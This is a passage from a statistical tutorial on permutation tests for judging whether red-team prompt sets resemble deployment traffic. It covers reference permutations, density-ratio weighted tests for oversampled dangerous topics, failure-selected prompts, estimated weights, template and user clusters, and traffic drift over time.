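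Σ_k w_k · 1{Σ_i w_i · 1{t_i ≥ t_k} ≤ α} ≤ α.

To prove it, we sort the numbers from largest to smallest, so the scores never decrease down the list. The numbers that qualify are the last one whose score is at most α and everything above it. Their total weight is exactly that last number's score, so it is at most α. If no number qualifies, the total is zero.

Theorem 1 follows in three steps.

1. Suppose the reference turns out to be a particular permutation σ′. Since X is exchangeable, σ′X has the same distribution as X, so we can replace X with σ′X in the formula for P without changing any probabilities. Undoing σ′ then cancels it, and σσ′⁻¹σ′X is just σX. The probability that P ≤ α is therefore the probability that Σ_σ q(σ) · 1{T(σX) ≥ T(σ′X)} ≤ α.

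2. The reference equals σ′ with probability q(σ′). Averaging over all references, the overall probability that P ≤ α is the expected value of

 Σ_σ′ q(σ′) · 1{Σ_σ q(σ) · 1{T(σX) ≥ T(σ′X)} ≤ α}.

3. This is the left side of Harrison's inequality, with the values T(σX) as the numbers and q(σ) as their weights. It is at most α for every possible X, so its expected value is at most α as well.

Theorem 2 follows from applying Theorem 1 with equal weights on the unordered collection of M + 1 permutations that the analyst drew, because given that collection, each permutation is equally likely to have been σ₀. The draws need to be exchangeable for this, but they don't need to be independent. An analyst who wants reversed pairs can therefore include the reverse of every permutation, shuffle the whole collection and take the first as the reference.

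Now return to the four prompts. If σ₀ leaves the file alone, P is 1/3 when the red-team prompts have the higher total, as before. If σ₀ is either of the swaps, the list contains the original order, one order with the traffic prompts in the red-team positions, and badc, which has the same T as the original. P is then 2/3. Whatever σ₀ is, P = 1 if the traffic prompts have the higher total. Altogether:

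| P | Probability | Probability of a P this small or smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The test at level 1/3 now has a false-alarm rate of 1/6 instead of 1/2. It is valid but quite conservative.

### Averaging over the reference

The correction also makes the result depend on a random draw. If the red-team prompts have the higher total, one evaluator may report p = 1/3 and another p = 2/3 from the same four prompts. Increasing M doesn't remove this randomness, because a single σ₀ affects every comparison. *Robust distribution-free tests for the linear model* (2025) makes this point about a related regression test. With a uniform distribution over a subgroup, the randomness disappears as the number of draws grows, but with a non-uniform distribution it remains.

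An obvious remedy is to average P over every possible σ₀, weighted by q, which gives one number that everyone can reproduce. In the four-prompt example, the average is (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = 5/9 when the red-team prompts have the higher total, and 1 otherwise.

An average of valid p-values need not be a valid p-value. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, then U and 1 − U are both valid p-values, but their average is always 1/2. The average is therefore at or below 1/2 with probability 1, while validity allows a probability of at most 1/2.

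The average of valid p-values is at or below α with probability at most 2α. To show this for α up to 1/2, let f(p) = 2 − p/α when p is below 2α, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of f for a valid p-value is at most the area under its graph, a triangle of height 2 and base 2α, so at most 2α. Because f is convex, f of the average is at most the average of the f's, so its expected value is also at most 2α. And f of the average is at least 1 whenever the average is at or below α, so this happens with probability at most 2α. Twice the average is therefore a valid p-value. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) credits this result to Rüschendorf, along with the fact that no factor smaller than 2 works in general.

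With the reference permutation, an evaluator who wants a 5% false-alarm rate should therefore reject only when the averaged p-value is at most 0.025. This is often stricter than necessary. In the four-prompt example, the average is valid without doubling because 5/9 occurs only half the time. But the evaluator usually can't know in advance that doubling is unnecessary.

Barber and Ramdas use the factor of two to rescue some of the faulty tests. For scores that may move only a limited distance, the analyst can permit half the distance and apply two random permutations in a row. No score then moves further than the original limit, and the false-alarm rate is at most 2α. For uncorrected balanced permutations of N prompts, they prove a bound of

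2α(1 − 1/k) + 2/k,

where k is at most N − 1, and equals N − 1 when N is a power of two. With 64 prompts on each side, k = 127, and a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of at most 11.5%. At the 0.1% level the bound is 1.8%, or 18 times the intended rate. Balanced permutations therefore seem tolerable for a single test at an ordinary level, after halving α, but not for thousands of tests with tiny cutoffs.

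### Copies from a hidden starting point

Theorem 2 is a special case of a method that Julian Besag and Peter Clifford published in 1989 for a different problem. Even when we can't sample directly from the distribution specified by the null hypothesis, we may be able to build a Markov chain that preserves it. The chain repeatedly makes random changes to a data set, and if the data come from that distribution before a step, they still do afterwards.

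If an analyst starts the chain at the observed data, runs it, and compares the results with the original, each copy may resemble the original too closely or differ from it systematically. Howes (2023), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests*, notes that when the analyst takes the copies one after another from a single run, the false-alarm rate can be of the order of √α, or about 0.1 for α = 0.01.

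Besag and Clifford's parallel method has two stages:

1. Run the chain backward from the observed data X for L steps, to reach a hidden starting point X*.
2. From X*, run the chain forward for L steps, M separate times, to get the copies X₁, …, X_M.

If the null hypothesis is true, running backward from X to X* gives the same joint distribution as starting at X* and running forward to X. So given X*, the observed data X have the same distribution as each copy X₁, …, X_M and are independent of the copies. That makes X, X₁, …, X_M exchangeable, so the rank of T(X) among T(X), T(X₁), …, T(X_M) gives a valid p-value. This holds even if the chain is too short for its final state to be nearly independent of its starting state.

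In the permutation test, a forward step applies a random permutation from q, and a backward step applies the inverse of one. The hidden starting point is σ₀⁻¹X, and the copies are σ_mσ₀⁻¹X. Besag and Clifford assume that the analyst knows the null distribution, at least up to a constant. The permutation test instead uses a chain that preserves every exchangeable distribution. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) used the parallel method to test distributions known only up to a constant.

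Without the backward run, the test can raise far too many false alarms, as an example from Barber and Ramdas shows. In their example, X is a standard normal number, and each step multiplies it by −0.8 and adds enough noise to keep the distribution the same. After one step, a high X usually becomes a low one, so nearly all the copies are smaller than the original. With T(X) = X and a very large number of copies, the false-alarm rate works out to about 29% at the 5% level. After two steps it is about 0.02%, because the sign has flipped back. For any chain that behaves the same in both directions, an even number of steps limits the false-alarm rate to 2α. We can treat the halfway point as a hidden start, but each copy has its own, so the p-value averages over hidden starts and its guarantee is again weaker by a factor of two. With one shared start the p-value is exactly valid, but it can vary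 a lot from one run to the next if the chain moves slowly.

### Weights on permutations and weights on prompts

These results still assume that the data are exchangeable. The proof of Theorem 1 uses this assumption in its first step, when it replaces X with σ′X. That step actually needs only that the distribution of X stay the same under permutations with positive weight, so an analyst can rely on a weaker symmetry, such as exchangeability within each language, by giving all other permutations zero weight. But changing the weights of the remaining permutations can't create a symmetry that the data lack.

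In the earlier example, a team oversamples flagged conversations, which make up 1% of traffic but about half of its collection. Suppose an evaluator draws one red-team prompt from this collection and 19 prompts at random from traffic, and lets T be 1 if the prompt in the red-team position is flagged and 0 otherwise. The ordinary test on the 20 rotations of the file gives p = 1/20 whenever the red-team prompt is the only flagged one. This happens about 42% of the time, even though the two sources differ only in the selection rule.

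Suppose the evaluator gives one rotation a weight of 0.24 and each of the other 19 a weight of 0.04, and uses the p-value from Theorem 1. When the red-team prompt is the only flagged one, p equals the weight of the rotation drawn as the reference. The test still rejects at the 5% level about 32% of the time. The rate is lower only because the reference is sometimes the heavy rotation, which gives p = 0.24. The weights are assigned to positions in a file and do not depend on which prompts the filter flagged. To correct for the selection, the test would have to weight the prompts themselves, because a flagged conversation was a hundred times as likely as any other to enter the collection.

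## Testing prompt sets that were selected with known weights

Suppose a red team samples prompts from traffic logs but, to provoke more failures, makes each prompt on a dangerous topic, such as malware or self-harm, four times as likely to be selected as a prompt on any other topic. If dangerous topics make up 10% of traffic, they make up 0.4/1.3, or about 31%, of the collection. The hypothesis Q = P is then false by design, and with enough prompts the ordinary permutation test will reject it, but the rejection shows only that the team oversampled dangerous topics as planned.

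It is more useful to ask whether the planned oversampling explains the whole difference. Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, developed a test for this. Let f be the distribution of traffic and g the distribution of red-team prompts (P and Q in the earlier notation). The null hypothesis is

H₀: g ∝ r f,

where r(x) is the selection weight of prompt x and ∝ means "is proportional to". Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so weights of 4 and 1 express the same hypothesis as weights of 1 and 0.25. The hypothesis is false if the team also did something it didn't plan, such as skipping prompts with typos. If r is the same for every prompt, we are back to Q = P and the ordinary test.

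### Unequal probabilities for the splits

Suppose H₀ is true and all the prompts are independent draws. The probability of a particular ordering of the pool is then a product with one factor per prompt. A prompt x in a traffic position contributes f(x), and a prompt in a red-team position contributes r(x)f(x), up to a constant. Since every prompt contributes its f(x) wherever it stands, these factors are the same for all orderings and cancel. Given the unordered pool, the probability of an ordering σ is therefore

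∏ r(Z_σ(i)) / Σ_σ′ ∏ r(Z_σ′(i)),

where both products run over the red-team positions and the sum runs over all orderings. The evaluator needs to know the weights but nothing about f, so the test still makes no assumption about how users write.

The evaluator draws H orderings with these probabilities and calculates p = (1 + b)/(1 + H), with b defined as before. If H₀ is true, the observed ordering is also a draw from the same distribution, so the usual ranking argument applies and p is valid for any statistic.

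In the earlier example with one red-team prompt and 19 traffic prompts, the ordinary test gave p = 1/20 when only the red-team prompt was flagged. If flagged prompts have weight 1 and others have weight 0.01, the flagged prompt had a probability of 1/(1 + 19 × 0.01), or 84%, of being in the red-team position, so the correct p-value is 0.84.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) calls variables weighted exchangeable if their joint density equals w₁(z₁) × … × w_N(z_N) times a function that doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. Ordinary exchangeability is the case where every wᵢ equals 1. Independent draws from different distributions are weighted exchangeable if the first distribution can produce every value that the others can. The definition also allows some kinds of dependence.

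Tibshirani and colleagues used the property for conformal prediction, which gives each prediction an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. In one experiment they predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections and selected the test cases with known unequal weights. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 82.2% of the time when calculated without the weights, and 90.8% when calculated with them.

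Kang and Nelson (2009) had already used unequal permutations for biased samples in *Permutation tests from biased samples for the equality of two distributions*. They tested whether two populations are the same when the sample from each has a selection bias. If the weights are w₁ for the first sample and w₂ for the second, this is H₀ with r = w₂/w₁. An evaluator could use this version if the traffic log is biased too, perhaps because the company stores long conversations more often than short ones. Kang and Nelson proposed an algorithm for drawing the permutations but, according to Bordino and Berrett, proved its validity only for large samples.

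### Four dangerous prompts out of ten

The calculation is short if the statistic only counts prompts on a given topic. Suppose an evaluator has five red-team prompts and five traffic prompts, and four of the red-team prompts but none of the traffic prompts are on a dangerous topic. Let T be the number of dangerous prompts in the red-team group. If the selection weight is 4 for a dangerous prompt and 1 for any other, a split with k dangerous prompts in the red-team group has weight 4ᵏ.

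| Dangerous prompts in the red-team group | Number of splits | Weight of each split | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 256 | 1,536 |
| 3 | 60 | 64 | 3,840 |
| 2 | 120 | 16 | 1,920 |
| 1 | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 252 | | 7,542 |

The ordinary one-sided p-value is 6/252, or about 0.024, so an evaluator who ignored the oversampling would reject at the 5% level. The weighted p-value accounts for the team picking dangerous prompts at four times the normal rate. It is 1,536/7,542, or about 0.20, so getting all four dangerous prompts in the red-team set is not surprising.

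With more than two categories, the probability of getting k_j red-team prompts from each category j is proportional to

∏_j r_j^(k_j) × C(t_j, k_j),

where t_j is the number of prompts in category j in the whole pool and C(t_j, k_j) is the number of ways to choose k_j of them. Statisticians call this Fisher's noncentral hypergeometric distribution. Standard software can draw from it directly, so the evaluator doesn't have to shuffle individual prompts at all.

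The evaluator can repeat the test for many possible weights and list those it doesn't reject. In the example, the p-value rises above 0.05 once the weight of a dangerous prompt is about 1.5, so the ten prompts are compatible with fourfold oversampling, but also with twofold or fortyfold. Bordino and Berrett applied this method to police stops in New York on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Comparing 82,626 stops of Black people with 6,383 stops of White people in 2011 and 2012, they could not reject that the odds of finding a weapon were five to six times as high for White people.

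### Shuffling by weighted swaps

Most interesting statistics depend on more than topic counts, and there are too many orderings to list. Bordino and Berrett draw them with a Markov chain that repeatedly swaps prompts between the groups. Each step works as follows:

1. Pair red-team positions with traffic positions at random, until the smaller group runs out.
2. In each pair, let a be the prompt now in the traffic position and b the prompt now in the red-team position. Swap them with probability r(a)/(r(a) + r(b)).

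The probability of a swap is 4/5 if only a is dangerous, 1/5 if only b is, and 1/2 if both have the same weight. An ordering with the dangerous prompt in the red-team position is four times as probable as the one with the two prompts exchanged, but the chain is only a quarter as likely to leave it, so equal probability flows in both directions and the distribution stays in balance.

If H₀ is true, the observed ordering already has the right distribution, and every step preserves it. Bordino and Berrett therefore start from the observed data and use Besag and Clifford's parallel method, with S steps in each of its two stages. The false-alarm rate is at most α for every S ≥ 1.

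A small S can still greatly reduce the test's power, because the copies are too similar to the original. For example, suppose a slower version of the chain considers only one pair per step, S = 1, and all the weights are equal. The first step leaves the observed ordering unchanged half the time. When it does, about half of the copies are identical to the observed data, so p is around 1/2 or higher. The test therefore can't reject much more than half the time, even if the two sets of prompts have nothing in common.

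The full version goes through many pairs at each step, so it mixes much faster. Bordino and Berrett used 50 steps and 99 copies in most of their simulations. They also released the test as a package for the statistics language R, *DRPT* (2025), and its manual, *Package {DRPT}*, lists the same numbers as defaults. With 99 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so testing at a stricter level requires more copies.

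### Statistics that allow for the weights

A statistic that works well for testing Q = P can be a poor choice for testing g ∝ r f. Suppose that prompts on dangerous topics tend to be long, so the planned oversampling of those topics makes the average red-team prompt longer than the average traffic prompt. Suppose also that the team unintentionally avoids long prompts. The two effects could cancel, leaving the same average length in both groups. The absolute difference in average length would then be smaller in the real data than in most of the weighted copies, and the test would miss the team's mistake.

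Bordino and Berrett therefore modify the maximum mean discrepancy to compare red-team prompts with reweighted traffic. With n traffic prompts and m red-team prompts, their "shifted MMD" gives each traffic prompt the weight λr/(n/m + λr) and each red-team prompt the weight 1/(n/m + λr). The constant λ makes the average weights of the two groups comparable. If g ∝ r f, the two reweighted distributions are the same. The denominators also limit the influence of any one prompt, since a traffic prompt's weight can't exceed 1 however large r is. Bellot and van der Schaar, in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test with Selection Bias*, also use a weighted distance, but to adjust for differences in background variables between two samples.

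A simpler approach is to thin the traffic sample until it has the same selection bias as the red-team set, then run the ordinary test. If 100 of 1,000 traffic prompts are dangerous, the evaluator would keep all 100 and a random quarter of the rest. This is valid, but it leaves only about 325 prompts. Reweighting the full sample instead gives an effective size of (Σw)²/Σw² = 1,300²/2,500 = 676 prompts, by a common rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues also use.

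Bordino and Berrett compared the two approaches in simulations with 250 observations in each group. In one simulation, f was a standard normal distribution and r(x) = exp(−4x²), so thinning keeps only about a third of the first sample. The weighted permutation test had more power than thinning in this simulation and in another with four categories and weights of 1, 3, 3 and 10.

### Shuffling only within topics

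If the weights depend only on the topic, the evaluator does not need them when shuffling prompts only within each topic, as in the earlier example with languages. Every such shuffle leaves the number of dangerous prompts in the red-team group unchanged, so all the resulting splits have the same weight. The ordinary p-value is therefore valid however much the team oversampled dangerous topics, even if nobody recorded the oversampling factor.

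The hypothesis is also weaker, because it requires only that red-team prompts on each topic have the same distribution as traffic prompts on that topic. It would still hold if a team planned to oversample dangerous topics fourfold but oversampled them tenfold. An evaluator who wants to check the oversampling factor needs the weighted test.

Shuffling within topics also requires prompts from both groups in the same topic. In the example with ten prompts, all four dangerous prompts are in the red-team set, so shuffling them changes nothing. The other six are one red-team prompt and five traffic prompts, which can be split in only six ways. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/6, even if the dangerous prompts are unlike anything a user would write. This problem is likely in practice because red teams look for topics that are rare in traffic.

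Sometimes the selection depends on a continuous quantity instead, such as a danger score between 0 and 100. The evaluator can divide the scores into bins and shuffle within each bin. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) studied when this works in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. The test is exact for the hypothesis that the groups match within each bin, but that hypothesis may be false even if the groups match at every individual score. For example, if a bin covers scores from 50 to 100 and the team prefers high scores, most red-team prompts in the bin might score above 90 and most traffic prompts below 60. The test could then reject even though the team selected only on the score.

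Narrower bins reduce this error, but they contain fewer prompts to shuffle. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) cites a theorem by Shah and Peters that limits tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. If such a test holds its false-alarm rate at α for all continuous distributions, its power is never more than α, so it is no better than rejecting at random. Kim and colleagues extended this result beyond purely continuous data. An evaluator therefore has to make an assumption, such as that prompts with similar scores have similar distributions.

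Under that kind of assumption, very small bins can work well. For 1,000 prompts, Kim and colleagues would recommend roughly 16 bins. Chen and colleagues instead consider sorting the observations by score and pairing neighbors, which would give 500 bins of two, and they prove that this reduces power by only a limited amount. The evaluator may look at all the scores when forming the pairs, but not at the texts or which group each prompt came from.

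### Prompts kept because a model failed

Red teams often keep a prompt because it made a model misbehave. Suppose a team takes prompts from traffic, runs each one through a model once, and keeps those that produce a failure. The selection weight is r(x) = s(x), the probability that this model fails on x. The team may not know these weights, even if it knows its selection rule exactly.

The weights also depend on how many times the team runs each prompt. If it runs each prompt k times and keeps those that produce at least one failure, then r(x) = 1 − (1 − s(x))ᵏ. With a single attempt, a prompt with a 50% failure probability is 50 times as likely to enter the collection as one with a 1% failure probability. With 100 attempts, the weights are about 1 and 0.63, so the first prompt is only about 1.6 times as likely to enter. A team that doesn't record the number of attempts can't reconstruct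 the weights later.

An evaluator could estimate s(x) by running the model on every prompt again, but rare failures make this difficult. A prompt with a failure probability of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no failures in 100 new runs. In that case its estimated weight would be zero, which implies that it could never have entered the red-team set. Counting the original failure as well would tend to make the estimated weights of red-team prompts too high, because the team chose those prompts for having failed. The actual split would then look more typical than it is, and the test could miss real differences. Predicting failure probabilities with a model fitted to other prompts is probably better.

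The true weight may be zero for many prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the judge is consistent, r(x) is 1 for every prompt that causes a failure and 0 for every other. Bordino and Berrett deal with zero weights by restricting the comparison to values where r is positive. Here, the evaluator discards the traffic prompts that the model handles correctly and runs an ordinary permutation test on the rest. If the model fails on one traffic prompt in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 leaves about ten prompts to compare with the red-team set.

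Zero weights are a more serious problem for predicting how a new model will behave. If every prompt has a positive selection weight r(x), an evaluator can in principle undo the selection by weighting each red-team prompt by 1/r(x). But if a collection includes only prompts that the old model failed on, any prompt it never failed on has zero weight. If the new model fails on some of those missing prompts, the evaluator cannot detect this by reweighting the collection. This matters for collections such as OpenAI's difficult conversations, which the company chose because its existing models had handled them badly.

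### Errors in estimated weights

When the weights are estimates, the test is no longer exact, but there is a limit to how wrong it can be. Let r̂ be the estimated weight function and r the true one. Bordino and Berrett prove that if g ∝ r f, then

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α + TV(ĝᵐ, gᵐ).

Here ĝ is the distribution proportional to r̂ f, and the superscript m stands for m independent draws, one for each red-team prompt. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

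To see why this holds, suppose a second red team draws its prompts from ĝ. For that team the estimated weights are correct, so the test rejects with probability at most α. The evaluator applies the same test to both teams' prompts, so the two rejection probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the two prompt sets. This argument requires the evaluator to choose r̂ and the statistic without using the prompts under test.

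The bound grows quickly with the number of prompts. Suppose again that dangerous topics make up 10% of traffic and the true weight is 4, but the evaluator believes it is 3. The evaluator expects 25% of red-team prompts to be dangerous, but the true share is about 31%. With 10 prompts, the total variation distance is about 0.16. With 100, it is about 0.48, so the bound on the false-alarm rate at the 5% level is 53%, which is too high to be useful.

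The bound covers the worst possible statistic, and many statistics do better. In this example, a one-sided test that counts dangerous prompts would have a false-alarm rate of about 35% with 100 red-team prompts and a very large traffic sample. That rate would rise with more red-team prompts, because the test would be more likely to detect the evaluator's error. A test that compares prompt lengths only within each topic would be unaffected by that error.

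A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. If p̂(x) is its estimated probability that x is a red-team prompt, then p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) estimates r(x) up to a constant. In Tibshirani and colleagues' experiment on aircraft wing sections, intervals computed with such estimated weights contained the true value 91.0% of the time, about as often as with the true weights. But one of their two classifiers sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

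If the classifier may use anything in the text, its weights will account for every difference between the groups, including the mismatches the evaluator wants to find, because almost any red-team set satisfies g ∝ r f for some r. The evaluator therefore has to restrict the weights in advance, for example to functions of the topic or of an old model's failure probability. Bordino and Berrett suggest splitting the data, estimating r on one part and testing on the other. In theory the first part should be much larger than the second, although, based on their simulations, less extreme splits may also work.

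One simulation drew f uniformly between 0 and 1 and used the true weight r(x) = 2x, so that H₀ was true. It estimated the weights from a separate sample, then tested 250 observations from each group, and repeated this 200 times. The table shows the false-alarm rate for each size of estimation sample.

| Weights | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logistic regression | 52.0% | 25.0% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
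| uLSIF | 9.5% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| True weights | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Linear logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the weight is a linear function of x, which is false when the weight is 2x. More data can't correct this, and the false-alarm rate was still 14% with the largest sample. The uLSIF method, which estimates the ratio of the two distributions directly, did much better. Bordino and Berrett think its false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the sample grows. That is plausible, but with only 200 repetitions, each figure has a standard error of around 1.5 to 2 percentage points, so there is no clear trend.

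They also tried a more realistic case using diamond data. They selected one group with weights that depended on a single measured feature, estimated the weights from 80% of the data, and used the other 20% to test whether diamonds with the same measurements had the same distribution of prices. When the distributions were the same, the test rejected between 3% and 8.5% of the time across all sample sizes and both methods of estimating the weights. When they differed, it rejected about 70% of the time at the largest sample size, 2,000. A competing test based on conformal prediction rejected more than 90% of the time, but its false-alarm rate reached 11% with one of the two methods.

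An evaluator who knows only a range for the weights can report the largest p-value over that range instead of estimating the weights. This p-value is valid if the range contains the true weight function, because it is at least as large as the p-value for the true weights. In the example with ten prompts, suppose the team is sure only that it oversampled dangerous topics by a factor between three and five. The p-value is about 0.14 for a factor of three and 0.26 for a factor of five, so the evaluator should report 0.26.

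## Repeated templates, repeated users and traffic that changes

The weighted tests correct for how a team selects its prompts, but they still treat the prompts as independent draws. Real collections often contain clusters of related prompts. A red team may fill in one template 25 ways, and one user may send dozens of messages. The pooled prompts are then not exchangeable, even if Q = P.

Such clusters are common. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities of language models, checked its own 200 harm queries for near-duplicates. The 66 queries from one source fell into 28 groups, the largest with 12 queries. Counting each group once leaves 162 distinct queries in the full set. Users in deployment traffic also have recognizable habits. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 users in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT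 conversations. After training on some of each user's prompts, its best system correctly named the author of a new prompt 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Traffic can contain templates too. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that many prompts sharing identical templates, for tasks such as translation, caused huge spikes of activity in WildChat-4.8M, a newer version of WildChat. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a filter for repeated phrasing cut the number of English conversations in that version from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

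### How clusters cause false alarms

Suppose a red team writes two prompts and enters each one twice, and the traffic sample contains two users' messages, each sent twice. The four distinct prompts differ in length. If both red-team prompts are longer than both traffic prompts, only one of the 70 splits of the eight prompts has a T as large as the real one, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70. But the pool contains only four independent prompts. If they all come from the same source, the two longest are both in the red-team set with probability 1/6, so a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of about 17%.

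Most clusters are looser than this. Let ρ be the correlation between two prompts in the same cluster, in whatever quantity the test averages. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, define it equivalently as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Take n prompts in clusters of size m, where each prompt has variance σ² and different clusters are independent. The variance of their sum has two parts. The prompts' own variances add up to nσ², and each prompt also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster, which adds n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

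(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, D. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes it to the survey statistician Kish.

Shuffling single prompts scatters each cluster over both groups. If there are many clusters, the shuffled differences between the two averages vary about as much as they would for independent prompts. For two samples of n prompts, their variance is about 2σ²/n, but if both samples have similar clusters, the variance of the real difference is D times as large. Suppose that both the real and the shuffled differences are approximately normal with mean zero. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the real difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations of the shuffled ones from zero, and the probability of this is

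2Φ(−1.96/√D),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Cluster size m | Correlation ρ | Design effect D | False-alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 15.5% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 28.8% |
| 20 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 42.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 11.0 | 55.4% |

Kaur uses the design effects in the second and third rows to show how much less information a benchmark built from templates contains than its number of prompts suggests. The fourth row uses a measured correlation, which *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports for 120 prompts that four models each answered five times. That correlation is between answers to the same prompt, so it is only a rough guide to the correlation between variants of one template. The last row, from Nugent and Kleinman's example, shows that even a tiny correlation matters if a few users send a thousand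 messages each.

Collecting more clusters of the same kind doesn't help, because the real and shuffled variances shrink together. If only the red-team prompts are clustered and the samples are equally large, the relevant factor is the average of D and 1. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the false-alarm rate is then about 10%.

Related prompts make free shuffling unreliable only when they have the same label. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated data with family relationships, such as measurements on twins. Free shuffling kept the false-alarm rate at 5% when either the measurements or the explanatory variable was unrelated within families, but not when both were related. Here the explanatory variable is the label "red-team" or "traffic", which is usually the same for every variant of a template and every message from a user.

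### Shuffling whole clusters

Shuffling whole clusters fixes this, because all the variants of a template then move between the groups together. In the example with duplicated prompts, there are only six ways to assign two of the four clusters to the red team, so the p-value becomes 1/6 instead of 1/70. In a simulation in *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), tests that did not account for the clusters had false-alarm rates as high as 14.2% at a nominal 5% level, while permutations that accounted for them brought the rates much closer to 5%.

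This test requires the clusters to be exchangeable as whole objects, including their sizes. Winkler and colleagues allow two blocks to be swapped only if they have the same size and the same internal covariance. If cluster sizes are random, they must follow the same distribution in both sources. Red-team prompts could easily fail this requirement, because a template might have 25 variants while most users send one or two messages. The test could then reject solely because the cluster sizes differ.

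An evaluator can restrict shuffling to clusters of the same size, but *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) warns that this may leave few permutations. Suppose there are four templates with 25 variants each, and four users who sent 3, 8, 12 and 25 messages. Only the user with 25 messages can be swapped with a template, which leaves five arrangements, so the p-value can't be below 1/5.

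The evaluator can also draw the same number of prompts at random from every cluster. This equalizes cluster sizes but not the correlations within clusters, and variants of a template are probably more alike than messages from one user. Suppose they draw five prompts from each of 10 templates and 40 users, with ρ = 0.5 for templates and 0.05 for users. By the normal approximation, a test that shuffles whole clusters and compares averages has a false-alarm rate of about 13%, because clusters vary more in the smaller group. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) offers a cutoff adjusted for such differences, but its guarantee is only asymptotic.

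Drawing one prompt from each cluster avoids the problem, because correlations within a cluster no longer matter, but it discards a lot of data. With ρ = 0.1, 100 prompts in 10 clusters estimate an average about as precisely as 53 independent prompts would, while one prompt per cluster leaves only 10. It also changes the hypothesis being tested, because someone who sent a thousand messages now counts as much as someone who sent one.

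Shuffling whole clusters also limits how small the p-value can be. Eight clusters can be split four against four in only 70 ways, so a one-sided p-value can't be below 1/70, or 1.4%, even if each cluster contains thousands of prompts. With five against five, the minimum is 1/252, or 0.4%. If four employees each write ten templates in their own style, there may be only four clusters rather than 40. If an attacker adapts to the model's answers, the whole campaign is one cluster.

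Methods that model the clusters instead of shuffling them can give smaller p-values, but many are unreliable with so few clusters. *GYROval* cites false-alarm rates of 8% to 12% at a nominal 5% with 11 to 20 clusters. In Nugent and Kleinman's simulations, a t-test on the cluster averages kept the rate close to 5% with as few as ten clusters. However, they simulated normally distributed data with equal cluster sizes, and prompt data may have neither property.

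### Traffic from different weeks

Traffic also changes over time. Hicke and Tomlinson studied conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed their habits very little. The shift came mostly from new users, who used the assistant differently from earlier ones.

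Old traffic may therefore differ from new traffic. With 500 independent conversations from each end of that period, a permutation test comparing only the share of lookups would reject at the 5% level about 99% of the time. A test comparing this month's red-team prompts with last year's traffic could also reject, even if the red team had copied its prompts from current users.

The problem remains if both samples cover the whole period but draw different proportions from its beginning and end. Suppose a red team copies 500 prompts faithfully from traffic, 80% of them from the end of the period, and the traffic sample has 500 conversations, 80% of them from the beginning. The expected share of lookups is about 52% in the red-team sample and 60% in the traffic sample, and the ordinary test would reject roughly 70% of the time.

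If each prompt has a date, the evaluator can restrict shuffling to prompts from the same week. This relies on what *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls within-block exchangeability. The weeks can differ from one another in any way, as the languages and topics could in the earlier shuffles. If no week contains both red-team prompts and traffic, p is always 1, because the evaluator can't separate the effect of the red team from that of the date.

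Shuffling within weeks doesn't remove clusters, so the evaluator still has to move all of a user's messages together. This is awkward if the user appears in several weeks. One solution is to pick one of those weeks at random for each such user, discard their messages from the other weeks, and then shuffle whole users within weeks.

### Checking every week

Since traffic changes, a company may want to repeat the comparison regularly. If it runs an independent test at the 5% level every week and the null hypothesis is always true, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 93% after a year. Reusing the same red-team prompts makes the tests dependent, which changes these numbers, but repeated testing still makes a false alarm more likely. For a year of weekly checks, the company could use a cutoff of 0.05/52, or about 0.001, each week. This keeps the chance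 of any false alarm during the year at or below 5% even if the tests are dependent, but the company has to fix the number of checks in advance.

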